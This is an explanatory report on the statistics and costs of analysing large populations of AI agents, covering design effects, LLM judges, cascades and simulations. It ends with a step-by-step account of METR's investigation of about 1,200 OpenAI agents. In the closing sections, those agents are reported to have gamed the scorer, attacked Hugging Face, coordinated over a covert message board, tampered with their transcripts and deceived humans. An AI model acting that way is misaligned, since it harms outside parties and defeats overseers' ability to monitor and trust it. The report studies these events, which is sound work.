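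With several runs, the simplest method is to calculate one rate per run and treat those rates as the data. Suppose five populations of 200 agents have rates of 2%, 4%, 5%, 9% and 30%. The average is 10% and the standard deviation is 11.5 points, so the standard error is 11.5/√5, or 5.1 points. This is more than five times the standard error calculated by treating the 1,000 agents as independent, which implies a ρ of about 0.14. The 95% confidence interval runs from zero to about 24%, though this is only a rough estimate because there are so few runs and their rates vary so much.

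The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing new samples from the data. This resampling must follow the same structure. Fiedler advises resampling the unit that matches the design of the evaluation. For replicated populations, that means drawing whole runs rather than individual agents or messages.

Human labels raise a similar problem if the analyst collects them in batches, each from a single agent. Suppose people label 50 messages from each of ten agents, and the judge's errors on one agent's messages have a correlation of 0.1, perhaps because it misreads that agent's abbreviations. The design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.1, or 5.9, so the 500 labels give about as much information as 85 independent ones. Drawing the 500 messages at random from the whole log avoids this loss.

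The formula simplifies by assuming that any two agents in a population are equally alike. Agents that often exchange messages may be more alike than the rest. Interacting can also make agents less alike. If every population of 100 ends up with exactly one coordinator, the share of coordinators is 1% in every run, and ρ is slightly negative. These populations then give a more precise estimate of that share than the same number of independent agents would. Researchers therefore have to estimate the correlation separately for each behaviour. Small populations may also behave differently from large ones, as Flint and colleagues found with their word-matching game.

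A count of how many of METR's 1,200 agents used the message board describes what happened in that run, and only missing records or wrong labels can make it wrong. Dependence between the agents becomes a problem when somebody uses the count to predict what another 1,200 agents would do.

### Dividing a fixed budget

The best use of the next pound depends on which error is larger. For a rate averaged over *k* runs, the standard error is roughly

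√(variance between runs / *k* + variance from labelling)

The table starts with four runs, the weaker delegation judge, tuned prediction-powered inference and 500 human labels spread across the runs. It then changes one thing at a time. The runs' true rates have a standard deviation of 3 points in one column and 0.5 points in the other.

| Design | Standard error if runs vary by 3 points | Standard error if runs vary by 0.5 points |
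|---|---|---|
| 4 runs, 500 labels, weaker judge | 1.71 | 0.86 |
| The same with 1,000 labels | 1.61 | 0.64 |
| The same with the better judge | 1.57 | 0.54 |
| The same with 8 runs | 1.34 | 0.85 |

If runs differ a lot, doubling the number of runs reduces the error more than doubling the labels or improving the judge. Even perfect labels for the original four runs would leave an error of 1.5 points. If the runs are nearly alike, adding more runs barely reduces the error, and improving the judge helps most.

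It usually makes sense to improve the judge first, because a clearer codebook or a stronger model gives better labels in every later run. With the weaker judge, an analyst would need about 1,500 human labels to match the accuracy the better judge achieves with 500. A better judge also produces fewer false flags for people to read.

The next step is a pilot with a few small runs and perhaps 100 labels, to get rough estimates of both variances. The most efficient number of labels per run is then

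(standard deviation per label / standard deviation between runs) × √(cost of a run / cost of a label)

For the weaker judge, the standard deviation per label is about 18.5 points. If the standard deviation between runs is 3 points and each run costs as much as 200 labels, the formula gives about 87 labels per run. A budget equal to the cost of 4,000 labels would then pay for 14 runs and 1,200 labels, with a standard error of 0.96 points. The standard error would be 1.54 points if the same budget went to 4 runs and 3,200 labels, and 1.48 points if it went to 19 runs and 200 labels.

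Using very few runs is a poor choice even when the formula seems to allow it, because the analyst also has to estimate how much the runs vary. A 95% confidence interval extends 12.7 standard errors either side of the average with two runs, 2.8 with five, and 2.3 with ten. Five runs is therefore a reasonable minimum for a claim about what a type of population tends to do. The human labels should come from all of the runs, since agents in one run may develop habits or abbreviations that the judge misreads.

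## What analysis costs and how to reduce it

Apart from human labels, most of the cost of studying a population comes from having models read the logs and from running the agents in the first place. The cost of reading is

cost = transcripts × tokens per transcript × passes × input price + output tokens × output price

A pass is one reading of the whole log. At an illustrative price of $2 per million tokens, one pass over the earlier hypothetical set of 1,000 transcripts, each 5 million tokens long, costs $10,000. Asking ten questions in separate passes costs $100,000. METR's investigation of about 1,200 agents cost roughly $400,000.

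Small units of analysis cost more to label than their length suggests. Suppose the same log consists of 10 million messages of 500 tokens, and a judge labels each one in a separate call. If every call repeats a 1,000-token codebook, the codebook adds 10 billion tokens, or $20,000. A 100-token explanation of each label would add another $10,000 at an output price of $10 per million tokens. Labelling 20 messages in each call would reduce the cost of the codebook to $1,000.

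### Cheaper ways to read the same log

The table gives the cost of answering the ten questions in different ways, excluding codebooks and output. It assumes that rereading cached text costs a tenth of the normal price, batch jobs are half price, and a small model costs $0.10 per million tokens.

| Method | Cost | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Ten separate passes | $100,000 | 10 × $10,000 |
| Ten passes with caching | $21,500 | $10,000 × (1.25 + 9 × 0.1) |
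| All ten questions in one pass | $10,000 | 1 × $10,000 |
| One pass as a batch job | $5,000 | half of $10,000 |
| One pass over a fifth of the text | $2,000 | a fifth of $10,000 |
| A cheap check, then a strong judge on 5% | $1,000 | $500 + $500 |
| A small model trained on labels for 1% | $600 plus training | $100 + $500 |

The simplest way to cut costs is to ask all ten questions at once. The risk is a halo effect, in which a judge's answer to one question influences its answer to the next. A judge that has just labelled an agent deceptive may read the agent's next message less charitably. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had three low-priced LLM judges make 5,003 judgements, both one criterion at a time and with all criteria together. Their main conclusions held either way. This is mildly reassuring, but the judges were reading essays, chatbot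 replies and short dialogues, not transcripts of millions of tokens.

With caching, the model's provider stores its processed form of the start of a prompt, so that later prompts beginning with the same text cost less. The analyst has to put the transcript before the question, because the stored part must match from the first word. According to METR's *Running Scout Scans*, Anthropic charges 1.25 times the normal input price to store text for five minutes and twice the normal price for an hour. With one question per transcript, the analyst would pay at least 25% more for input and gain nothing. METR's scanners rarely reuse a prompt, so METR leaves caching off by default. When the analyst asks several questions in a row about the same transcript, caching saves money with almost no downside, because it doesn't change what the judge reads.

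Providers often charge less for batch jobs, which may take hours to finish. The delay matters little for a final run with a settled codebook, but it slows the work when the analyst is still revising the codebook after every test, or when an analysis agent needs one answer before it can choose its next query.

Filters save money by reducing the amount of text to analyse. One example in Meridian Labs' *Custom Scanners* looks for swearing by loading only the agent's own messages and comparing them with a list of words, without calling a model. METR's software can take a list of transcripts from a database query, such as one for agents that accessed a shared queue.

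The drawback of a filter is that the results don't show what it removed. One of METR's example filters keeps only transcripts with a score above 0.5. This is sensible for finding agents that cheated their way to a good score, but it would miss agents that cheated and still scored badly.

### When a sample is enough

A random sample costs far less than any of these methods, and for common behaviour it is usually good enough. If agents delegate work in 10% of the 10 million messages, a random sample of 1,000 messages will estimate that rate to within about two percentage points. Reading them costs $1, plus the cost of the codebook and any context.

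The same sample would probably miss a behaviour that occurs in one message in 10,000, even though the log contains 1,000 cases. The chance of including at least one is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%

The analyst needs about 30,000 messages for a 95% chance of finding at least one case. Finding no cases in 1,000 messages shows only that the rate is probably below 0.3%, which allows for up to 30,000 cases in the log.

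Stratified sampling helps when the analyst has some idea where to look. Suppose a search for the word "queue" selects 100,000 of the 10 million messages, and these contain 900 of the 1,000 cases. If the analyst draws 500 messages from this group and 500 from the rest, the chance of finding at least one case is 99%, compared with 9.5% for a simple random sample of 1,000. But the 500 messages from the rest will almost certainly contain no cases, which is consistent with a rate of up to 0.6% in the remaining 9.9 million messages, or about 59,000 cases. Stratifying therefore gives the analyst examples to study but barely improves the estimate of how common the behaviour is.

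### Cheap and distilled judges

In distillation, a small model learns to imitate a large one. The large model labels a sample, the analyst trains the small model on those labels, and the small model labels the rest. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) cites several small judges trained on machine-made data, including the fact-checker MiniCheck.

A distilled judge tends to copy its teacher's mistakes, and changing the codebook means collecting new labels and retraining the judge. The judge also needs enough examples of each behaviour, but a random 1% of the 10 million messages would contain only about ten cases of a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 messages. Distillation therefore suits common labels in a settled codebook.

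Analysts can also buy cheap, ready-made judges. One kind, the decision model, returns a probability for each permitted label and writes no text. Li and colleagues compared JEV, a decision model from the company TypeSafe, with 16 other judges. The table shows some of their results on two benchmarks in which a judge picks the better of two answers. RewardBench covers ordinary chat, safety and reasoning, and JudgeBench has harder questions with objectively correct answers.

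| Judge | Fee per 1,000 judgements | RewardBench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| JEV | $0.04 | 92.5% | 78.6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | $0.39 | 89.1% | 64.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | $0.51 | 92.1% | 76.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $6.09 | 92.9% | 93.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | $12.18 | 92.5% | 93.1% |

Price is a poor guide to accuracy here. GPT-5.6 Sol did at least as well as GPT-6 Astra at half the price, so testing a few models against one's own labels may save more money than any sophisticated method.

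JEV scored within about two points of GPT-6 on tasks where the answer could be found directly in the text, such as checking a claim against supplied evidence. It scored 7 to 28 points lower on tasks that required more reasoning, such as mathematics, code and logic puzzles. Neither Li and colleagues nor Rao and Callison-Burch tested agent logs, but if the same pattern holds there, a cheap judge might do well at deciding whether a message assigns work and badly at deciding whether a repair is correct.

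Rao and Callison-Burch compared LLM judges with two decision models, JEV and Perplexity's Decider (a fine-tuned open-weight model with 27 billion parameters), on nine sets of items that people had also judged. The LLM judges cost 16 to 357 times as much, but were significantly more accurate than either decision model in at most 6 of 27 comparisons.

On essays by language learners, the three LLM judges gave the same mark as the human raters in only 14% to 30% of cases. The Decider did so in 47% or 51%, depending on how the researchers posed the question, and the raters agreed with one another 51% of the time. On most of the sets with graded scales, JEV and the LLM judges gave lower marks than people did, possibly because the raters followed conventions that the written criteria left out. Switching to a more expensive judge doesn't fix errors caused by a rule missing from the codebook.

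### Cascades

A cascade runs a cheap check on everything and an expensive judge on only part of it. For example, the cheap check reads 5 billion tokens at $0.10 per million, for $500. It sends 5% of them, or 250 million tokens, to a judge at $2 per million, for another $500. The total is $1,000, compared with $10,000 if the judge read everything.

The strong judge can reject false alarms from the cheap check, but it never receives the cases that the cheap check missed. If the log contains 1,000 cases and the cheap check forwards 800, a strong judge with a sensitivity of 0.95 will confirm 760 of them, whereas it would have found 950 by reading the whole log. An analyst can loosen the cheap check so that it forwards 20% of the text instead of 5%, which raises the total cost to $2,500. If the looser check catches 950 cases, the strong judge will confirm about 900.

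Checking a random sample of the rejected messages is a weak test of what the cheap check missed. In the example, the check missed 200 cases among 9.5 million rejected messages, so a random sample of 1,000 has only a 2% chance of including one. A better test is to collect known cases another way, such as from clusters or a person's reading, and count how many the cheap check passes on.

A different kind of cascade sends items to the stronger judge when the cheap judge's confidence is low, whichever label it prefers. Li and colleagues accepted JEV's choice between two answers when JEV gave it a probability of at least 0.9, and otherwise used GPT-6's choice. They fixed this threshold before testing it on 1,610 new pairs. The cascade sent 31.5% of the pairs to GPT-6, and these contained 85% of JEV's errors. It was right on 93.4% of all pairs, compared with 92.5% for GPT-6 alone, at 41% of GPT-6's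 fee. It could beat GPT-6 because JEV was right on some pairs that GPT-6 got wrong.

The saving depends on how hard the items are. The cascade cost 27% of what GPT-6 alone would have cost on the RewardBench pairs, and 67% on JudgeBench. In a live test on 570 pairs from two unfamiliar sources, it matched GPT-6's accuracy exactly, but it passed 74% of the pairs on to GPT-6 and saved only a quarter of the cost.

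The threshold has to come from the analyst's own data. The analyst labels about 100 items, runs both judges on them, and chooses the lowest threshold at which the cascade loses no more than two points of accuracy compared with the strong judge. The measured loss is uncertain with so few items, so Li and colleagues recommend requiring that even a pessimistic estimate of it stays within two points. This requirement reduced the risk of exceeding the limit from about 45% to about 5%. With GPT-5.6 as the strong judge, choosing by the measured loss alone gave a threshold of 0.7, which met the limit on the selection items but lost 4.8 points on JudgeBench, probably because only 32 of the selection items came from that benchmark.

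A confidence threshold can't catch errors the cheap judge makes confidently. JEV was more often confidently wrong when the worse answer was written more elaborately. When it had to judge whether free-form replies contained invented facts, with no evidence to check them against, its confidence was unrelated to whether it was right. GPT-5.4 did hardly better than chance on the same task. Labelling an agent's account of its own work without the matching tool results could have a similar problem.

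The strong judge may also repeat the cheap judge's errors. Rao and Callison-Burch found that, on the items where JEV was most confidently wrong, the LLM judges gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if the errors had been independent. Even with the best possible thresholds, chosen in hindsight, their cascades improved on the best single judge by at most 2.7 points. The difference from Li and colleagues' results may be largely due to the tasks. A reasoning model can correct a mistake in logic, but on a matter of taste or convention both judges may share the same biases. Analysts can therefore expect a cascade to save money, but not necessarily to improve accuracy.

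Earlier claims for cascades were bolder. *FrugalGPT*, an influential early system, cut costs by up to 98%, according to *Pay for Hints, Not Answers* (2026), which also notes that the savings shrink when the small model often fails. In an extreme case from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a cheap judge that did little better than chance passed 92% to 100% of items on to the next model. Adding a third model can help if the confidence scores reliably separate right answers from wrong ones. In *Is Escalation Worth It?* (2026), a third model raised accuracy on four of five benchmarks, but the researchers had simulated scores that made this separation very well.

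### Running the population

If every agent makes one model call a round, the cost of running a population is roughly

cost = agents × rounds × (fixed tokens + messages read × tokens per message) × input price + output

The fixed tokens are the instructions in every prompt. The table's figures are for 2,000 fixed tokens per prompt, messages of 100 tokens, 100 rounds and a price of $2 per million tokens. They exclude the cost of output.

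| What each agent reads in a round | 1,000 agents | 2,000 agents |
|---|---|---|
| A new message from every other agent | $20,380 | $80,760 |
| New messages from ten agents | $600 | $1,200 |
| New messages from ten agents, plus all earlier ones | $10,500 | $21,000 |
| New messages from ten agents, with cached instructions | $240 | $480 |

When every agent reads every other agent's messages, doubling the number of agents quadruples the cost, because twice as many agents each read twice as much. If each agent reads only a fixed number of others, the cost just doubles. Keeping every old message in an agent's prompt can cancel most of that saving, because the agent has to process them all again each round. Developers often replace old messages with a summary, but the summary may drop a promise or a warning that would have mattered later.

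Agents whose prompts start with the same instructions can also share computation, because the provider can process that part once. Simulations can go further and run most agents without a language model. In *GASim* (2026), 100 of 10,000 agents use a small Llama model, and a single neural-network calculation updates the opinions of the rest. A 30-step simulation took 0.67 hours instead of 6.69. Most of that saving came from retrieving the 100 agents' memories without a language model, which cut retrieval from 316 minutes to 19.

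Archetypes reduce the number of model calls by letting similar agents share the model's answers. Suppose a million agents fall into 500 groups by age, job and district. The program describes a typical member of each group to the model and asks 20 times what that person would do, which takes 10,000 calls instead of a million. If 12 of the 20 answers are to stay at home, each agent in the group stays at home with a probability of 0.6. Rare choices tend to disappear, because an action that a group's members would take 1% of the time has an 82% chance of not appearing in any of the 20 answers. If it doesn't appear, none of the group's agents can take it.

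### What large simulations achieve

Chopra and colleagues used archetypes in AgentTorch (2024). They compared the resulting simulations with real data on infections and employment, as Itkin recounts in *Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies* (2026). OASIS (2024), a social-media simulator, supports up to a million agents. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that not all of them are active all the time and that not every action calls a model. AgentSociety (2025) put over 10,000 agents in a simulated city, where they moved about, worked and spent money.

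The largest test in the recent work is Zheng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *APS*, with 10 million agents. Over eight rounds of news about an imaginary chemical attack on a subway, each agent chose among five options. Asking every agent every time would take 80 million calls, and APS used 209,900. In each round it works as follows:

1. It divides the agents into groups with similar profiles and asks the model what a selection of agents from each group would do.
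2. It also asks about the most unusual agents individually, so that the groups don't absorb them.
3. Every other agent gets a weighted mix of the answers from the most similar agents in its group.
4. It asks the model about a random sample of those other agents and uses the average difference to correct the totals.

Step 4 is essentially prediction-powered inference, with the model's own answers in place of human labels. In a test with 10,000 agents and the same number of calls, the correction reduced the error from 0.075 to 0.019. The error is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the estimated distribution of choices and the full simulation's, and it is 0 when the two are identical.

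The error of 0.094 for 10 million agents is not small. On the usual scale from 0 to 1, it is about the difference between a 50–50 split and an 83–17 split. Only 54% of agents ended with the choice they made in the full simulation. Someone who only wants the overall distribution may not need the whole method. With 10,000 agents and the same number of calls, a simple estimate from a stratified sample had an error of 0.016, compared with 0.011 for APS.

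Making fewer calls doesn't reduce the running time in proportion. APS made 381 times fewer calls than the full simulation but was only about nine times faster (26.6 hours instead of 9.56 days), because grouping the agents and updating their records took most of the time. The 10-million-agent runs used a free model, so they mainly required time and ordinary computing.

*GenWorld* (2026) uses no language model while its simulation runs. With 200,000 agents deciding every 15 minutes, a simulated day would need about 19 million model calls. At half a second each, they would take 111 days to run one after another. *GenWorld* instead converts the agents' behaviour into tables of probabilities beforehand, and a lookup takes about a millionth of a second. The agents can then choose only from actions already in the tables, so the method is better suited to simulating commuting than an unexpected event.

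Some of these simulations are now fairly inexpensive. *CityReal* (2026), another city simulation, costs about $248 to calibrate, which is done once, and its daily cost is roughly proportional to the number of agents.

These figures are for agents that pick from short lists or make brief decisions, whereas the agents METR investigated wrote and ran software. One call probably couldn't serve several agents of that kind, because even two agents with the same instructions are soon working with different files. Simulations with millions of agents therefore don't show that researchers can cheaply study millions of working agents.

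### Predicting large populations from small measurements

A researcher may be able to avoid running a large population by measuring how single agents respond and calculating the rest. For a word-matching game, *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) measured the model's probability of choosing each word after every possible history of recent rounds, then used a table of these probabilities to simulate populations. If an agent remembers five rounds, with two possible words for itself and two for its partner in each, there are 4⁵ = 1,024 full histories and 341 shorter ones. Those 1,365 entries cover all 2 million choices that a population of 10,000 would make in 100 rounds. The simulated populations closely matched those run with the model itself.

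This works because so little varies in the prompt. Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, found that leaving out even one relevant detail can ruin the prediction. Their 1,000 agents decided whether to share a political post after learning how many of the accounts they followed (their contacts) had shared it. An agent with 10 contacts almost never shared a post that 2 of them had shared. When 20 of 100 contacts had shared it, which is the same fraction, the probability that the agent would share it was between 20% and 94%, depending on the post. Predictions that included the number of contacts closely matched the full simulations, but those that ignored it were wrong about when a post would spread widely, and the error grew when some agents had far more contacts than others.

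Measuring single agents can take more queries than running the whole population. Baumann and Starnini queried the model 200 times for each combination of number of contacts and number of sharers, up to 155 contacts, for a total of over two million queries per post. A single run of their 1,000 agents, with an average of five contacts, takes at most about 5,000. Most of the two million queries cover the few agents with very many contacts. If no agent had more than 15, the measurements would require 120 combinations and 24,000 queries, about as many as five runs. The measurements can then be reused for any number of runs and for other networks with the same range of contacts.

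Some mechanisms work in a small group but stop working in a large one. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Predicting the scale limits of social mechanisms in agent societies*, studied agents that could give money to a partner and pass on reports about partners who kept it. In a group of 8 agents, the reports led to ten punishments, some of which set off others. In a group of 64, there were 945 opportunities for a report to reach a decision, and none did.

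Wu and Xiao predict such failures by multiplying how often information reaches a decision by how much it changes the decision:

effect = sum over all channels of (share of decisions reached × change in behaviour when reached) + interactions

The share of decisions that a relevant report reaches can often be worked out from the program's code, and short tests on single agents can measure how much a report changes behaviour. In a simulation with fixed rules, gossip spread privately, with each victim telling four random agents. As the population grew a hundredfold, the share of decisions reached fell from 75% to 1.3%. A public record kept the share near 93% and had an effect of about −0.48, which is about −0.52 per decision reached. Multiplying −0.52 by the share that gossip reached gives an expected effect of about −0.39 in the small population and −0.007 in the large one. Gossip's effect did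 almost vanish in the large population, although agents still responded to it in the same way.

The population size at which gossip fails should grow in proportion to the number of agents each report reaches and to how long they remember it. Simulations confirmed this when agents had unlimited memory. In an earlier design with limited memory, the failure size grew much more slowly than predicted, probably because new reports pushed out old ones. A researcher can use a calculation like this to choose which sizes to test, but needs at least one larger run to check it.

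Statistical models fitted to agents' past behaviour are another substitute that needs testing on the whole group. Itkin fitted simple formulas to 9,455 recorded discussions among 32 agents. Including neighbours' opinions improved predictions of an agent's next opinion in all 16 settings, but improved group forecasts only under some conditions. When such a model generates every opinion itself, its early errors feed into its later predictions. In another test, a much simpler model fitted to the first three rounds gave better group forecasts than one that included the network of contacts.

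There is less evidence on whether cheaper models can replace expensive ones, and it is not encouraging. When Flint and colleagues' agents had to agree on "her" or "his", populations built on Qwen and Phi settled on "her" and those built on GPT-4o and Llama settled on "his", although all four models had almost the same preference individually. In Wu and Xiao's tests, agents built on five of six models became less generous after a report that a partner had kept the money, but by different amounts. The direction of an effect may therefore carry over between models more often than its size. Results can also change under the same model name. In one case, the share of agents that gave money when they had no information rose from about 60% to 93% within days.

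*Agentopia on a Consumer GPU* (2026) shows how much researchers may have to change to fit a smaller budget. The original Agentopia had 100 agents, a model with 397 billion parameters and ten simulated years. The consumer GPU version had five agents, a model with 8 billion parameters and a target of one year, and about 10% of its activity records contained no response. Because the two versions differ in so many ways, comparing them can't isolate the effect of the smaller model. Researchers who want to use a cheap model for most runs should first run it and the larger model in simulations of the same size and compare how the populations behave.

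## An investigation of about 1,200 agents, step by step

METR carried out this investigation with Redwood Research, another non-profit that studies the risks of AI. They analysed real logs in very little time, using text patterns, random samples, LLM judges and analysis agents, so the investigation is a good test of how these methods work in practice.

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent has to break into a program through a specific security flaw. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks are impossible. While looking for ways to cheat, some agents discovered that they could leave messages for one another in OpenAI's store of software packages. About 1,200 agents used this message board, mostly to work out how to fool the program that scored their answers. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company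 that hosts AI models and datasets, largely to try to learn how the scorer worked. Around 95% of these attackers ran on an unreleased research model, and around 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company detected suspicious activity on 19 July and disclosed the incident two days later.

### Six days with the logs

The three investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood. The Indian Express reports that they could study the logs only in OpenAI's offices, where they stayed until ten each night. OpenAI first invited them for two days, then asked them back twice because important questions remained unanswered.

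| Visit in 2026 | Transcripts available | Tokens allowed per minute | Progress by the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, later about 285 | 40 million | METR was too unsure of its data for confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | 180 million | It had mapped the kinds of messages, but didn't know how sophisticated the coordination was |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | 400 million | It had identified the main coordinators and joint projects |

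METR used roughly $400,000 in API credits, or about $300 per transcript. OpenAI supplied the credits free, and METR took no payment.

The limit on tokens per minute mattered as much as the money. METR gives no exact lengths, but if the 1,300 transcripts averaged 5 million tokens each, reading them all once would take 2.7 hours at 40 million tokens a minute and 16 minutes at 400 million. METR eventually searched the whole set for twelve behaviours. At one pass per behaviour, that would take over 32 hours at the lower limit, most of a two-day visit, and a little over three hours at the higher one.

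Safety filters caused another delay. GPT-5.6 Sol normally runs with classifiers that block dangerous hacking requests. These at first interfered with the analysis of hacking logs, so OpenAI had to give METR access to the model without them.

### From 20 million entries to a set of messages

OpenAI's copy of the relevant part of the package store contained about 20 million files and directories. The agents had written their messages as directory names, nearly always starting with "zz". The tool they used listed names in reverse alphabetical order, so these names appeared at the top. METR kept the 1.2 million entries that began with "zz", about 6% of the total.

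METR and an OpenAI researcher examined a sample of the 18.8 million entries that this filter had removed. They found traces of agents trying to cheat, but nothing that looked like deliberate communication. It is therefore unlikely that the filter removed a large part of the conversation, though the sample could have missed rare messages.

Most of the 1.2 million entries were pieces of files, which the agents had to split because names had a length limit. A program sorted the entries with regular expressions (patterns for matching text). For example, a name starting with "zzASK" counted as a question, and one starting with "zzHOLD" as coordination.

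| Category | Entries |
|---|---|
| Pieces of files | 1,048,169, forming 5,855 files |
| Information and ideas | 37,597 |
| Questions and requests | 19,327 |
| Results | 6,753 |
| Coordination | 3,854 |
| Automated logs | 3,146 |
| Uncategorised | 81,751 |

METR put about 93% of the entries into a category, but this figure mostly reflects the file pieces. Among the 152,428 entries outside the recognised files, the patterns categorised only 46%. METR believes the rest are mainly more pieces of files, plus a few thousand messages. It left them uncategorised because looser patterns might have produced more false positives.

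The file count is among the most reliable results. A program joined the pieces in order and successfully decoded 4,489 files. Wrongly joined pieces would rarely produce a valid compressed archive, so successful decoding is good evidence that the pieces were sorted correctly. The other 1,366 were incomplete or corrupted but had clear signs of being files.

METR's figure of about 63,000 messages seems to cover only information, questions and results, which come to 63,363 for 7 to 13 July. Adding coordination messages and automated logs raises the total to 70,288. The difference doesn't affect METR's conclusions, but it would matter to anyone comparing this board with another population.

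The patterns also classify a message by its opening, which may not match its purpose. For example, METR quotes a message in which a coordinator assigns another agent to search part of Hugging Face's network. The message begins with "zzR", the usual opening for a reply, so the patterns would count it as information rather than coordination. The count of 3,854 coordination entries therefore probably understates how much the agents coordinated.

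Sometimes a message's text doesn't show what triggered it. Some agents set up scripts to send a message to the board when the scorer read their answer. The patterns found 351 such messages, but METR expects that most are false positives. An agent could easily set off its own script by accident, and the message would look the same.

### How METR learned that most of the activity was missing

OpenAI had chosen the first 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's systems. Using this set on its second visit, METR could trace only three of 15 messages about the attack to their authors.

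Three out of 15 is consistent with a share of about 7% to 45%, so METR probably had a minority of the activity, but the sample was too small to estimate the share precisely. OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack and traced 25% of them. After allowing for authors that the search had missed, it estimated the share at roughly 30%.

For the third visit, OpenAI used a much simpler rule and selected every ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July that contained the board's address followed by "zz". This produced 1,196 transcripts, some of which METR already had. The rule is better because it doesn't depend on what an agent did after finding the board. A search for signs of an intrusion is likely to miss agents that organised other projects, and one of those was the most important coordinator.

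METR repeated the sampling check and concluded that its 1,300 or so transcripts covered well over 95% of the agents' activity, counted by author. Many transcripts lacked some of their agent's actions, so the share of activity on record was a bit over 90%. METR separately concluded, from the times and estimated durations of container resets, that the resets had erased about 3% to 4% of the activity.

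The extra data changed the account substantially. In a post on X, Greenblatt writes that the team learned about the main coordinator and the broad structure of the agents' projects only on the third visit, and understood much of this only on the last day of that visit. Higher token limits helped, but more computing could not have recovered actions from transcripts that METR didn't have.

These percentages apply only to the main board during one week. OpenAI estimates that the board carried at least 95% of the unsanctioned communication through its package store. METR finds this estimate plausible but didn't check it carefully. Agents had also altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts, and METR can't rule out changes it didn't notice.

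OpenAI set the period under investigation, which excluded the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own systems. The Indian Express quotes Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, as saying that the investigation covered only a small part of what happened, and arguably not the most important part. The dataset is nearly complete for the one week it covers, but that doesn't address his objection about what was left out.

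### Times, writers and readers

To test its method for estimating when actions happened, METR hid about 139,000 known times and estimated them. The estimates were within a minute of the true time in 90% of cases and within five minutes in 99.8%.

This test makes the method look more accurate than it is, because known times tend to cluster and an estimate is easiest to get right when there are known times just before and after it. METR therefore asked OpenAI for the true times of 20 tool calls. METR had read ten of the times directly from a transcript, and these were right to within seconds. It had estimated the other ten, which fell in between, and these were right to within a few minutes.

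Ten estimates are too few to rule out occasional large errors. If one estimate in ten were badly wrong, a sample of ten would contain no bad ones 35% of the time. In the larger test, the worst error was about nine hours. One event seemed to predate the board, and METR thinks either its time or its label was wrong.

METR also needed to know who had written and read each message, because many messages made little sense alone. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ajeya Cotra* interview, Cotra says that the limit on directory names forced the agents to write tersely, and that they used other conventions she still doesn't understand. For example, the board's first message asked for an idea about a flaw with "NO CONSUMER". According to the transcript of the agent that wrote it, this meant that the program discarded the data the flaw produced, so the flaw could not reveal the answer.

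This context came from a database that METR built from GPT-5.6 Sol's lists of important messages. For each stretch of a transcript, Sol listed the five most important messages written and the ten most important read, with a short summary of each. The database contains about 110,000 messages, including failed attempts to post, and METR estimates that it counted 2% to 10% of messages twice.

With the database, METR could trace work from one agent to another. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received an assignment that led back to the main coordinator, the successor to PHASEONE10841. With a sample this small, the true share could be anywhere from about 17% to 48%.

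METR also estimates that this coordinator sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active, with its share falling from about 20% on 9 July to about 5% on 11 July. These percentages are uncertain because METR counted the coordinator's assignments and the board's total in different ways, possibly using different definitions of an assignment.

### Labelling behaviour and measuring importance

For each of the twelve behaviours, METR had GPT-5.6 Sol go through every transcript and list the most relevant passages. The behaviours included attacking Hugging Face, helping other agents without any clear benefit, deceiving humans, and alerting humans. Sol explained each passage, gave it a subcategory where one applied, and rated its importance from 1 to 5. An analysis agent then read the highest-rated passages and a random sample of the rest, and wrote a report.

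METR reports no sensitivity or specificity for these labels, so readers cannot correct the counts for the model's errors. How tampering is defined could also change a result considerably. METR says at least 20% of agents showed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. Its earlier estimates, which used looser criteria and included some other kinds of tampering, were around 50%.

Automated searches reduced the time people spent reading transcripts, but they produced more reports than people could read. METR didn't have time to use much of the material on large joint projects or team structures, although these were central to its questions.

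METR also labelled messages by project. An analysis agent developed a list of 56 subcategories, starting from METR's rough notes, and a second OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Terra, assigned each message to one of them. METR did this at the last minute and didn't check how much surrounding text Terra had received. It noticed that Terra often confused tampering with transcripts and tricking the scorer, so it merged the two groups in its charts. This was sensible because, although the merged category is less informative, confusing the two groups no longer affects the total.

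Counting messages gives a trivial remark as much weight as a discovery. METR therefore also measured importance by how much each message changed its readers' behaviour. Each time an agent read and reacted to a message, Sol rated the change from 1 to 5. The importance of a project in a given hour was

importance = sum of (rating)² over all reads of the project's messages in that hour

METR chose to square the ratings, which makes the result depend heavily on a few high ones. A message that makes a single agent abandon its plan, with a rating of 5, adds 25 points, more than the 20 points added by a message that 20 agents read and that is rated 1 for each of them.

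Counting only the important messages can change the result. On the afternoon of 11 July, more than half of the board's messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face. Among messages that METR's classifier rated highly important, the share was about 90%.

The ratings are still a model's estimates of influence. To find out whether agents would have acted differently without a message, METR would have had to rerun them without it. Neither METR nor OpenAI's own researchers could do this, or run the whole population again, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the research model behind most of the agents.

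### What the analysis agents got wrong

METR's analysis agents often managed large trees of sub-agents, and together they produced well over a thousand pages of reports. At two minutes a page, one person would need more than 33 hours to read them once, without checking anything against the logs. METR says that the reports were often hard to follow and did not highlight the most important findings.

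Some errors went unnoticed for a while. An analysis agent missed a large amount of data when preparing an early draft of a figure. Another reported made-up differences between two sets of transcripts. A third searched all the transcripts for anything interesting. Many of its claims did not hold up when checked, but it found some real conflicts between agents.

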